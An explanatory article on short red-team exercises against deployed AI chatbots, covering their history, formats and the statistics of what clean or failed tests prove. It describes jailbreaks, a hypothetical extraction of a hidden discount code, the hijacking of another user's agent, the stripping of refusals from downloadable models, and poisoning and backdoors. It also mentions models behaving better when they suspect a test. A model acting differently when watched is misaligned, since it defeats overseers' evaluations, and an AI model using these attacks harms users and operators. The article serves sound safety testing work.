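# Short red-team exercises on deployed AI: what they can show, and how to design and repeat them

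## What a short red-team exercise is and who runs one

An AI red-team exercise is an organised attempt to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In a short exercise, the organisers usually fix the number of hours or days in advance, and testing stops when the time runs out, whatever the testers have found. Audit offices, regulators, government safety institutes, universities and companies run such exercises, many of them on chatbots already in everyday use. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes four steps that most exercises on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media) have followed: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, then analyse the evidence so that developers can correct what went wrong and test later models.

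### The product and the model inside it

The target is usually a deployed system, meaning the product people use, which includes much more than a model. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) defines a model as the component that is produced by machine learning on training data and turns inputs into predictions, and a system as the machine, robot or cloud service that contains it. In a chatbot, the model is a large language model, which generates a reply to whatever the user types (the prompt). The company adds filters, standing instructions that the user never sees, tools such as web search, and user accounts with rules about who may hold one.

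Safeguards, meaning everything intended to stop harmful use, sit in all of these parts. For example, when someone wants an answer that the company does not want its product to give, an account check may keep them out, or a filter may block the prompt before the model receives it. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to refuse requests of that kind. Another filter may delete the answer before the user sees it, and the company may later notice a pattern in the user's conversations and close the account. Products differ in which of these safeguards they have. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, encountered several when it covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusals, removal of information and suspended accounts.

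Testers who reach the model directly through a programming interface (API) bypass any filters and account rules that exist only in the consumer app, so they may find failures that no customer would encounter. They may also miss failures that arise only in the product. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University (2025) gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. Testing the language model alone will not reveal weaknesses in those exchanges.

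### Attackers, successes and who decides

A harmless example makes the other terms easier to follow. Suppose a railway company runs a help chatbot whose standing instructions contain a staff discount code and an order never to disclose it.

Before testing starts, the organisers need a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can use and what counts as success. For the railway, the attacker might be a passenger with an ordinary account, no programming skills and a free evening, who wants a cheaper ticket and succeeds if the real code appears on the screen. An employee with a grudge and access to internal documents would require a different threat model and a different test.

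If the passenger asks for the code directly, the chatbot will probably decline. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Here it might be a conversation that hides the request in an innocent-looking task until the chatbot reveals the code.

A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether an output counts as a failure. Even checking for a leaked discount code takes some care, because language models make things up, and an invented string that looks like the code is not a leak. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) divides automated testing into an attack model, a judge model and the target, so one AI system attacks, another marks the results, and people may read only a sample.

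The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successes. If six out of forty attempts produce genuine codes, the rate is 15 per cent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) is devoted to the hard question of when, if ever, this rate can be treated as a measurement of how safe the chatbot is.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators imitate attackers to test classified systems. In the 1990s,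 organisations began to hire "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work.

Outsiders became part of computer security in a different way. According to Singh and colleagues, the press and governments portrayed hackers as criminals in the 1980s, but in 1998 senators in Washington heard the hacker group L0pht explain why computer security had to improve, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws. AI developers later borrowed from both traditions. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022, Google DeepMind used one language model to generate test cases for another, OpenAI brought in experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and let them decide what counted as harmful.

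The general public joined in August 2023, when more than 2,200 people tested eight language models at an event with White House backing at the hacker conference DEF CON. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most general models to red-team them and share the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the practice was already established. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) credits the order, together with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with making red-teaming a standing part of AI evaluation. The Trump administration has also widened the government's testing of unreleased models. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, extended the programme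 to Google, xAI and Microsoft. Industry handbooks include an eight-phase manual from the *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project of OWASP, a software-security organisation.

### What the name now covers

The term "AI red-teaming" has narrowed. After the 2023 event, CSET asked what it meant and observed that typing clever prompts into a chatbot is more like stress-testing software than like the break-ins that security professionals call red-teaming. When its staff returned to DEF CON a year later, CSET (2024) found that, with some exceptions, people there now used the term as shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing".

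Red-teaming only with text prompts leaves out a lot. An attacker can steal the model and run it without the developer's controls, or copy private data that the model can reach through a connected service. An attacker can also poison the training data by planting material that distorts what the model learns, or install a backdoor so that a particular trigger word changes the model's behaviour. Many AI systems also do not take text prompts. According to CSET, prompting and conventional security testing assess different things and cannot replace each other.

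Majumdar and colleagues define red-teaming more broadly, as an exercise in critical thinking that should run from the first idea for a product to its retirement. They think it should ask, among other things, whether the problem needed AI at all. Some practitioners agree. One told Singh and colleagues, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," and said the job was to tell clients that they needed a risk assessment.

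This wider sense of red-teaming is closer to the military original, but nobody can examine a company's whole development process in two days, and an outside institution often has access only to the chat window. Prompting is then reasonable, but readers are misled if they take "we red-teamed the product" to cover theft, poisoning and the surrounding software as well. Even specialists do not share a definition. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop acknowledged that the field had no agreed best practices, and some disputed that red-teaming has to be adversarial. Whoever commissions an exercise should therefore specify in writing which kinds of attack they want, and the published results should list the kinds that the testers tried.

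### Other ways to test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems on the same questions. Red-teamers can instead adapt to the system in front of them and search for its worst behaviour, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key advantage over benchmarks. In practice the two overlap. For example, a red-teaming program that sends the same thousand attack prompts to every model is very nearly a benchmark.

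Long expert engagements look for flaws that take months to find. According to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute spent May to August 2025 testing and improving the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse. OpenAI describes a partnership with CAISI that had already lasted more than a year. In an example of what longer work can find, CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought a set of software vulnerabilities in its agent was useless to an attacker because of other defences. Researchers then combined the vulnerabilities with a known technique for hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts.

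A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. It keeps many people looking for a long time and costs the company little when they find nothing. But the company has limited control over where they look, and unsuccessful searches usually leave no record.

The purpose of monitoring live use is to learn what real users, including hostile ones, do with the product. In GAO's technology assessment *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers said they watch for policy breaches after release, and one said it restricts offenders from further use. Only someone with access to the logs can do this monitoring, and the harm may already be done by the time a breach appears in them.

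A short exercise is quicker than a long engagement and more flexible than a benchmark. Unlike monitoring, it is also open to outsiders. It does not replace any of these methods, because it tests the product at only one point in time and its findings depend on who was available that week.

### Formats, lengths and access

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on AI red-teaming, 38 of them with human attackers, and found exercises lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. Of the nine human exercises they sorted by duration, two took less than an hour, four took hours to days and three took weeks. Fifteen of the nineteen human exercises they sorted by size had fewer than 100 testers.

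Public events last a day or a weekend, but each participant may get much less time. At DEF CON in 2023, participants had 50-minute slots, according to Friedler, Singh and colleagues in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. Companies agree to take part, so participants attack with permission, normally through an interface that the organisers supply. Some events are more selective. The Decoder describes a two-day exercise in October 2024 in which the US standards agency NIST and the organisation Humane Intelligence gathered about 40 researchers at a security conference in Virginia.

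In an in-house workshop, an organisation's own staff, perhaps with invited specialists, typically spend a day or two testing a system that the organisation builds or plans to buy. One healthcare exercise in the review by Feffer and colleagues split its participants into twelve groups of three to five. Developers who test their own product have the best access, since they can read its standing instructions and switch off individual filters, while buyers usually see less. FedScoop reported in 2025 that the US General Services Administration, which offers commercial models to government staff through its own platform, has a team that tests them for resistance to attack and for hate speech.

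In a contracted test, an outside firm or research group attacks the system, usually for several days to two weeks. The contract specifies the testers' access, which may include a test account, an API key or documents on how the system works. The Japan AI Safety Institute treats choosing and contracting the third party as a formal planning step, alongside budgeting.

In a covert audit, the auditors test the public product without the developer's knowledge, using it as a customer would and facing the same safeguards. GAO's covert audit took less than 12 hours on each platform. Not every institution can do this. Feffer and colleagues asked AI companies for permission to attack their models and got no reply. They were unwilling to break the companies' terms of service, so they did most of their experiments on models whose files anyone can download.

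### Why institutions keep them short

Money is the obvious reason to keep a red-team exercise short. The expense includes reviewing the results as well as the attackers' time. According to CSET, participants at the 2024 DEF CON event had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad output, and a team of judges worked through the whole weekend assessing their reports by hand.

People who can do the work are also scarce. A useful team needs someone who knows how to attack language models and someone who knows the subject, such as a doctor who can tell whether medical advice is dangerous. Few people have both kinds of expertise, and those who do have other jobs. Majumdar and colleagues cite evidence that prolonged exposure to harmful material can also harm testers psychologically. CSET treats limited time and capacity as inherent to testing, and as why most exercises look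 at a single model in isolation.

Deadlines also keep these exercises short, such as a regulator's hearing, a company's launch or the last day of a conference. Developers keep replacing models and adjusting filters, so a six-month study may describe a version nobody can use any more. Attackers work faster than that. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* mentions researchers who reported getting round the safeguards of a new system one day after its release.

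## What a found failure and a clean result each prove

An institution that commissions a red-team exercise usually wants it to support one of three claims: that a failure is possible, that it happens at a certain rate, or that it never happens or is too rare to matter. Suppose the failure is that a passenger gets the railway's chatbot to reveal the staff discount code. Two days of testing can easily be enough to prove that the code can leak, but they cannot prove that it never will, and they are often too short even to show that leaks are rare.

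### One reproduced failure

If a tester gets the chatbot to reveal the real code, then does it again in a new conversation, that proves the chatbot can leak it. A thousand earlier refusals do not change that, because one true instance is enough to show that something can happen.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the testers' procedure has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reporting a failure in a system that cannot produce it. A reproduced finding then multiplies the odds that this system can produce the failure by about 100. A clean result, in which the testers find no failure, leaves those odds almost unchanged however many prompts they sent, because a system that fails very rarely would probably have passed too.

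The factor of 100 depends on the procedure's false-alarm rate, which can be much higher than one in a hundred. *Agentic Security* describes an automated attack program that reported many successful jailbreaks. When people read the outputs, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, and the scoring program had only searched for that phrase (*Agentic Security*, 2026). The paper estimates that the pattern-matching scorers supplied with most such tools catch about 90 per cent of genuine successes but also flag about 30 per cent of harmless replies. If one attempt in a hundred really succeeds, only about 3 per cent of the successes that such a scorer reports are genuine. Repeating the attack with the same scorer does not help, since it will probably make the same mistake. A person has to read the output, and preferably a second tester should reproduce the failure from a fresh account.

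An attack that works in only three of twenty fresh conversations still proves that the failure is possible. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal in one conversation and a leak in the next.

A found failure proves less about real-world harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, without asking whether anyone could use it. Reports also rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. These omissions hardly matter for a leaked discount code, which works for anyone who has it, but they matter a great deal for dangerous technical advice, where the exercise has shown only that the safeguards failed.

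### From a count to a rate

Three leaks in twenty attempts is a rate of 15 per cent. With so few attempts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent; intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 per cent of such experiments. Even a precise rate would describe only this attack, which somebody went looking for. Across all passengers' conversations, the code could leak almost never until somebody posts the attack online, and much more often afterwards.

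Kaur makes the same point about harm rates in general. The rate that testers observe for the same model can change with how they attack it, how they score its answers, which threat model they use and how they choose their inputs.

Kaur sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from test results. The test needs enough trials to separate a real difference from luck (statistical sufficiency). Its inputs have to represent what the system will encounter in use (distributional validity), and Kaur finds that two well-known sets of attack prompts look quite unlike ordinary traffic. Finally, good behaviour has to extend beyond the exact test inputs (structural generalisation), because a model may have learned to refuse certain phrasings without becoming any safer.

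More trials help only with the first condition. If the railway's chatbot leaked its code only in French and every tester wrote in English, a hundred thousand clean conversations would put no upper limit on the leak rate among French-speaking passengers.

Wording alone can make a similar difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trickery, and estimated how often other models would answer harmfully. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and almost one in five with the worst rephrasing. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have missed the problem.

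### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that Kaur's conditions on inputs and generalisation hold, that the testers find no failures, and that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one gives no information about the next. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* trials are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. At any higher rate, the testers would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

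The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper on medical statistics by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. After 300 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate much above 1 per cent, but a rate of one in a thousand is still possible.

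The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 of them. Kaur calculates that no failures in that many trials gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. With no failures in 2,100 trials, the bound is 0.14 per cent, or one in 701. These bounds are one-sided, meaning the whole 5 per cent allowance for error goes to the upper end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) splits the allowance between both ends, which gives a somewhat higher upper bound from the same data. Anyone publishing a bound should therefore state whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

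An upper bound is easy to misread as an estimate. "Below 0.57 per cent" is compatible with a true rate of zero or of one in 200. It helps to ask instead how often a clean result would occur if the system had a problem of a given size. The table gives Kaur's answers.

| Independent trials | Misses a 1-in-100 failure | Misses a 1-in-1,000 failure | Misses a 1-in-10,000 failure | Misses a 1-in-100,000 failure |
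|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of missing a failure below 5 per cent, testers need 299 trials if it occurs once in 100 attempts, 2,995 if it occurs once in 1,000, and almost 300,000 if it occurs once in 100,000. A handful of people typing for two days can run 299 trials and perhaps, with some automation, 2,995.

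### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A regulator may care less about the worst rate still possible than about whether the clean result is a reason to trust the system more. For this, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. The riskier hypothesis is that the system fails at rate *p*, and the safer one is that it fails at half that rate. The ratio for a clean result is

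[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

and multiplying the prior odds of the riskier hypothesis by this number gives the new odds.

The same number of clean trials is weaker evidence against the riskier hypothesis when the failure is rarer. Suppose 520 trials are clean and both hypotheses were equally likely at the start. If the riskier rate is one in a hundred, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability of the riskier hypothesis falls from 50 to about 7 per cent, a big change for a test of modest size. If the riskier rate is one in a thousand, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44 per cent.

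How much a clean result must lower the odds that a system is unsafe depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. A clean result must then reduce those odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 trials for a failure rate of one in a hundred, 9,204 for one in a thousand and 92,097 for one in ten thousand.

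When failures are rare enough, even a large test with a clean result is weak evidence of safety. If 100,000 trials are the most that anyone can run, a clean result cannot even halve the odds in favor of the riskier rate once that rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that where a catastrophic misuse might be this rare, institutions should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular misuse is this rare, since the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers can partly help, because it will record failures more often and a test may be able to detect the more common event. The result then concerns borderline answers, and somebody has to argue that these are a good guide to the serious ones.

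### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. The next table uses Kaur's figures for 520 trials to show the factor by which each result changes the odds between the two hypotheses.

| Riskier rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times towards safer | 6.8 times towards safer |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times towards safer | 1.8 times towards safer |
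| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards safer | 1.5 times towards riskier |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards safer | 1.95 times towards riskier |

In the top row, even the single failure is evidence that the system is the safer one. A system that fails once in a hundred attempts would average about five failures in 520, and one that fails half as often would average between two and three, so a single failure is more likely to come from the safer system. The failure and the clean result are equally strong evidence when the less safe system fails about once in 750 attempts, and the clean result is stronger if that system fails more often. But the clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when that rate is between about one in 750 and one in 375. At higher rates, both results point towards safety, and the clean result does so more strongly.

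The finding also depends on comparing a bad failure rate with one half as high. This is sensible for rude or mildly inaccurate answers, which every chatbot sometimes produces, but not for a failure that an institution cannot accept even once. If the safer hypothesis is that the railway's chatbot never leaks its code, one genuine leak refutes it, and no run of clean results, however long, can be as conclusive. Anyone quoting Kaur's result in defence of a system therefore first needs to know whether the dispute is about how often a failure happens or whether it can happen at all.

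### A campaign is one trial

Everything so far has relied on independent trials, which human red-teamers rarely produce, because a good attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt. Kaur calls such a series of attempts a campaign and counts it as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed, with nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these methods in their own favour by counting the messages separately.

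A short exercise may contain only a few campaigns, but one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it reliably separates weak systems from strong ones. Suppose a team would break 90 per cent of systems with a certain weakness and report success against only 10 per cent of acceptable systems. One clean campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it cuts the odds of the weakness ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same for a one-in-a-thousand failure. Two clean campaigns cut the odds 81-fold.

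Now suppose the team succeeds against 90 per cent of weak systems and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. Its attack success rate looks just as impressive, yet five clean campaigns together reduce the odds that the system is weak less than eightfold. At 90 per cent for both, a clean result provides no evidence, because the team is equally unlikely to fail against either kind of system. All these percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

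### Why the testers need a positive control

To measure how often a team would find a weakness, the organisers need a positive control, which is a system known to have that weakness. The railway could switch off one safeguard in a copy of its chatbot, confirm that the copy can leak the code, and give it to testers who do not know which version they have. If the testers cannot extract the code from the weakened copy either, their clean result on the real chatbot is very little evidence that the code is safe. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

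A control run only a few times gives a rough estimate of the team's success rate. If five out of five campaigns break the weakened copy, the true rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, by the same kind of calculation as the rule of three. If we use 55 per cent instead of 90 and keep the 10 per cent for acceptable systems, one clean campaign halves the odds instead of dividing them by nine. This is still much better than having no control, which would leave the organisers to guess the success rate.

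The control also has to resemble the target. If the control is a copy with an obvious flaw, finding it shows only that the testers can find obvious flaws. The rate at which testers report success against acceptable systems is even harder to measure, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit where no estimate exists. Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, can also distort the comparison. If the target behaves better when it suspects a test and the control does not, the team's success against the control overstates what it would have found in the target.

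### Similar attempts count for less

Even attempts that do not build on one another may not be independent. Testers have favourite tricks, and prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 when attempts in the same group are no more alike in outcome than attempts from different groups, and 1 when all attempts in a group have the same outcome.

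A standard correction from survey research, the "design effect", accounts for this correlation. With *m* attempts per group and a correlation of ρ, it equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect. A design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22 per cent wider.

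Published correlations vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models name in their answers, the correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the study's 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within each group was about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to around 130 independent questions. Neither study involves attacks, so the figures are only a rough guide for red-teamers.

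Kaur gives a safety example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts produced a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal, and the 95 per cent interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. Multiplying the four prompts by five would not give the number of harmful responses, because only about half the responses to one of those prompts were harmful.

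### Eight testers, forty conversations each

Suppose eight testers each hold 40 conversations with the railway's chatbot, and nobody gets the code. If we make the simplest assumption, that these are 320 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the leak rate is about 0.93 per cent. A leak that occurs once in a thousand conversations would have been missed about 73 per cent of the time. Anyone who began with even odds between a leak rate of one in a thousand and one in two thousand should now give the higher rate a probability of about 46 per cent. The exercise is therefore very weak evidence about a leak this rare, although it is decent evidence against one that occurs once in fifty conversations.

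However, each tester has habits, so one tester's conversations tend to be alike. With a within-tester correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, and the effective sample is only about 65 conversations. With that sample size, the formula gives an upper bound of about 4.5 per cent.

That correction is approximate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) notes that an effective sample size matches the variance of an estimate only roughly and cannot replace the real sample size in a guarantee. The effective size also depends on what is being estimated. In one of the paper's experiments, the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Kaur likewise advises against using the effective size in the exact formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate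 vary between groups of attempts. For the railway, with the same correlation of 0.1, that model gives an upper bound of about 2.4 per cent.

| How the organisers count | 95% upper bound | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 leak |
|---|---|---|
| 320 independent conversations | 0.93% of conversations | 73% |
| Correlation 0.1, beta-binomial model | about 2.4% of conversations | about 88% |
| Correlation 0.1, effective sample of 65 | about 4.5% of conversations | about 94% |
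| Eight campaigns | 31% of campaigns | not comparable |

The last row applies if each tester learned from one conversation to the next, as most would. There are then eight trials, and the rate is the share of such testers who would get the code at some point in 40 conversations. It could be as high as 31 per cent. This is a different quantity from the others in the table, and it may be more useful to a railway worried about a determined passenger with time for many attempts. The row also assumes that the eight testers worked separately, because if they swapped ideas there was arguably only one trial.

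The correlation of 0.1 is also an assumption, and the organisers cannot check it from an exercise in which every conversation ends the same way, because the results contain no variation from which to estimate how alike one tester's attempts are. They have to take a figure from earlier exercises that found failures, or show the result for several values. At the 0.258 in *Who Gets Named*, the 320 conversations would be worth about 29 independent ones, and at a correlation of 0.9 about nine, hardly more than the number of testers.

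### Why no clean result proves absence

With enough independent trials the upper bound can become very small, but it never reaches zero. This matters in practice for language models. Nazeri and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse makes harmful answers less probable but rarely impossible, because the model samples each word from a probability distribution.

Angell and colleagues tested this by repeatedly giving five small, openly available models the same 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

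An automated judge marked all these answers, so the exact percentages could be too high. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63 per cent of requests as failures after that many tries, even if every answer were harmless. The wide spread between the models suggests that false alarms don't explain all the failures. The models also ran without the filters and account checks of a commercial product.

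Whether a rare failure matters depends on how many people use the system. Angell and colleagues calculate that a failure that occurs in one in a million requests will happen on average once a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. Testers in a two-day exercise have practically no chance of seeing it.

Testers with access to a model's internals can study rare failures without waiting for them to occur by chance. Angell and colleagues made an altered version of each model that misbehaves more readily, sampled from it, and corrected mathematically for the alteration. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Nazeri and colleagues steer the model towards harmful answers to a prompt and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a harmful answer to that prompt, so they can prove that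 a failure is possible even when ordinary sampling would almost never produce it. An auditor who has only the chat window cannot use either method.

None of this covers kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws. Statisticians have a method for estimating what has not yet been seen, which began with the problem of estimating how many animals belong to unrecorded species. If many kinds of failure have turned up exactly once, there are probably more to find. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply this idea to software by dividing the number of defects seen exactly once by the number of reports. They call the result an upper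 bound on the chance that the next user encounters a new defect, but the bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 25 reports, it fell below the true value almost half the time. The method doesn't help after a clean exercise, because the estimate is always zero when no defects have been found.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid whenever the testers decide to stop. In records of real people using AI coding agents, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that this chance was below 10 per cent. The method requires sessions that represent real use, or that differ from it in a known way, and red-teamers hunting for weaknesses do not produce such sessions. Li and colleagues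 add that no sampling method can limit the expected damage from a failure that is too rare to detect and could do unlimited harm.

### The charge of "security theater"

A clean result proves so little that it is fair to ask what companies and governments gain by announcing that they have red-teamed a system. The best-known criticism comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which examined six exercises, on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 104 research papers. Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk "verges on" security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. This is narrower than the criticism's later reputation suggests, and they accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors.

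They had several reasons. Testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to provoke, and left harder ones unexplored. The organisers published examples of their findings in only half of the six cases. Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led developers to withhold the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether anything had been fixed. Releasing a model after repairing its flaws is reasonable, so the missing information about repairs is the more serious complaint. Without it, Feffer and colleagues feared, red-teaming could become a stamp of approval. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further, arguing that organisers can adjust the threat model to suit their idea of safety and then cite the exercise whenever the public is worried.

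In all six cases in the same 2024 study, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which partly answers the scepticism. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges the scepticism and responds with case studies from the company's own work. Such cases are good evidence that red teams find real flaws, but they cannot show how many flaws the teams missed. Microsoft was also testing its own products.

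Kaur agrees with much of the criticism but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. Kaur argues that they provide real but limited evidence, and that the limits can be calculated before testing starts. This convincingly answers the complaint that the results mean nothing, but does less to address the complaint that nobody acts on them. Kaur also proposes publishing the harms, the failure rates the test should detect and the decision criteria in advance, which would help with the second complaint. The railway would then have to say before the exercise what it will do if the code leaks.

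Kaur also acknowledges weak points in the calculations. The mathematics is elementary and decades old, and the harm rates are assumptions, because published estimates for leading models are scarce. Kaur expects the broad conclusion to hold, that tests of ordinary size are adequate for failures that occur once in a hundred attempts and inadequate for those that occur once in ten thousand, but does not vouch for the exact percentages. The treatment of campaigns requires estimates of two success rates, and the control used to estimate one of them may not represent the target well. Kaur adds that if attackers who adapt as they go turned out to find rare failures in far fewer trials than random sampling needs, a short exercise could support stronger claims than these tables allow.

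## Setting the length: how results depend on hours, attempts and skill

A few hours may be enough if skilled attackers find weaknesses quickly, but if they need weeks, a short exercise will usually find nothing even when the system is weak. The best public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which times how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for one its developer released six months later. A one-hour exercise would probably have broken the older model but not the newer one. A clean result therefore shows only that these particular testers found nothing in the time they had.

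### How long experts take

Both of AISI's tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else. The tester of the 10-minute model found and applied an attack that was already public, while the testers of the 7-hour model had to invent one. AISI links such progress to extra layers of safeguards, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to developers' greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

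The time also depends heavily on the developer and on the kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of AISI's red team, Davies gives approximate figures for both.

| What differed | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Two kinds of harm, same model | 10 minutes (harms other than biological misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
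| Latest models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Organisers cannot tell how long a model will take to break from how capable it is. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the effort a developer puts into its defences matters much more. Models that anyone can download are especially quick to break, because an attacker can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate filter.

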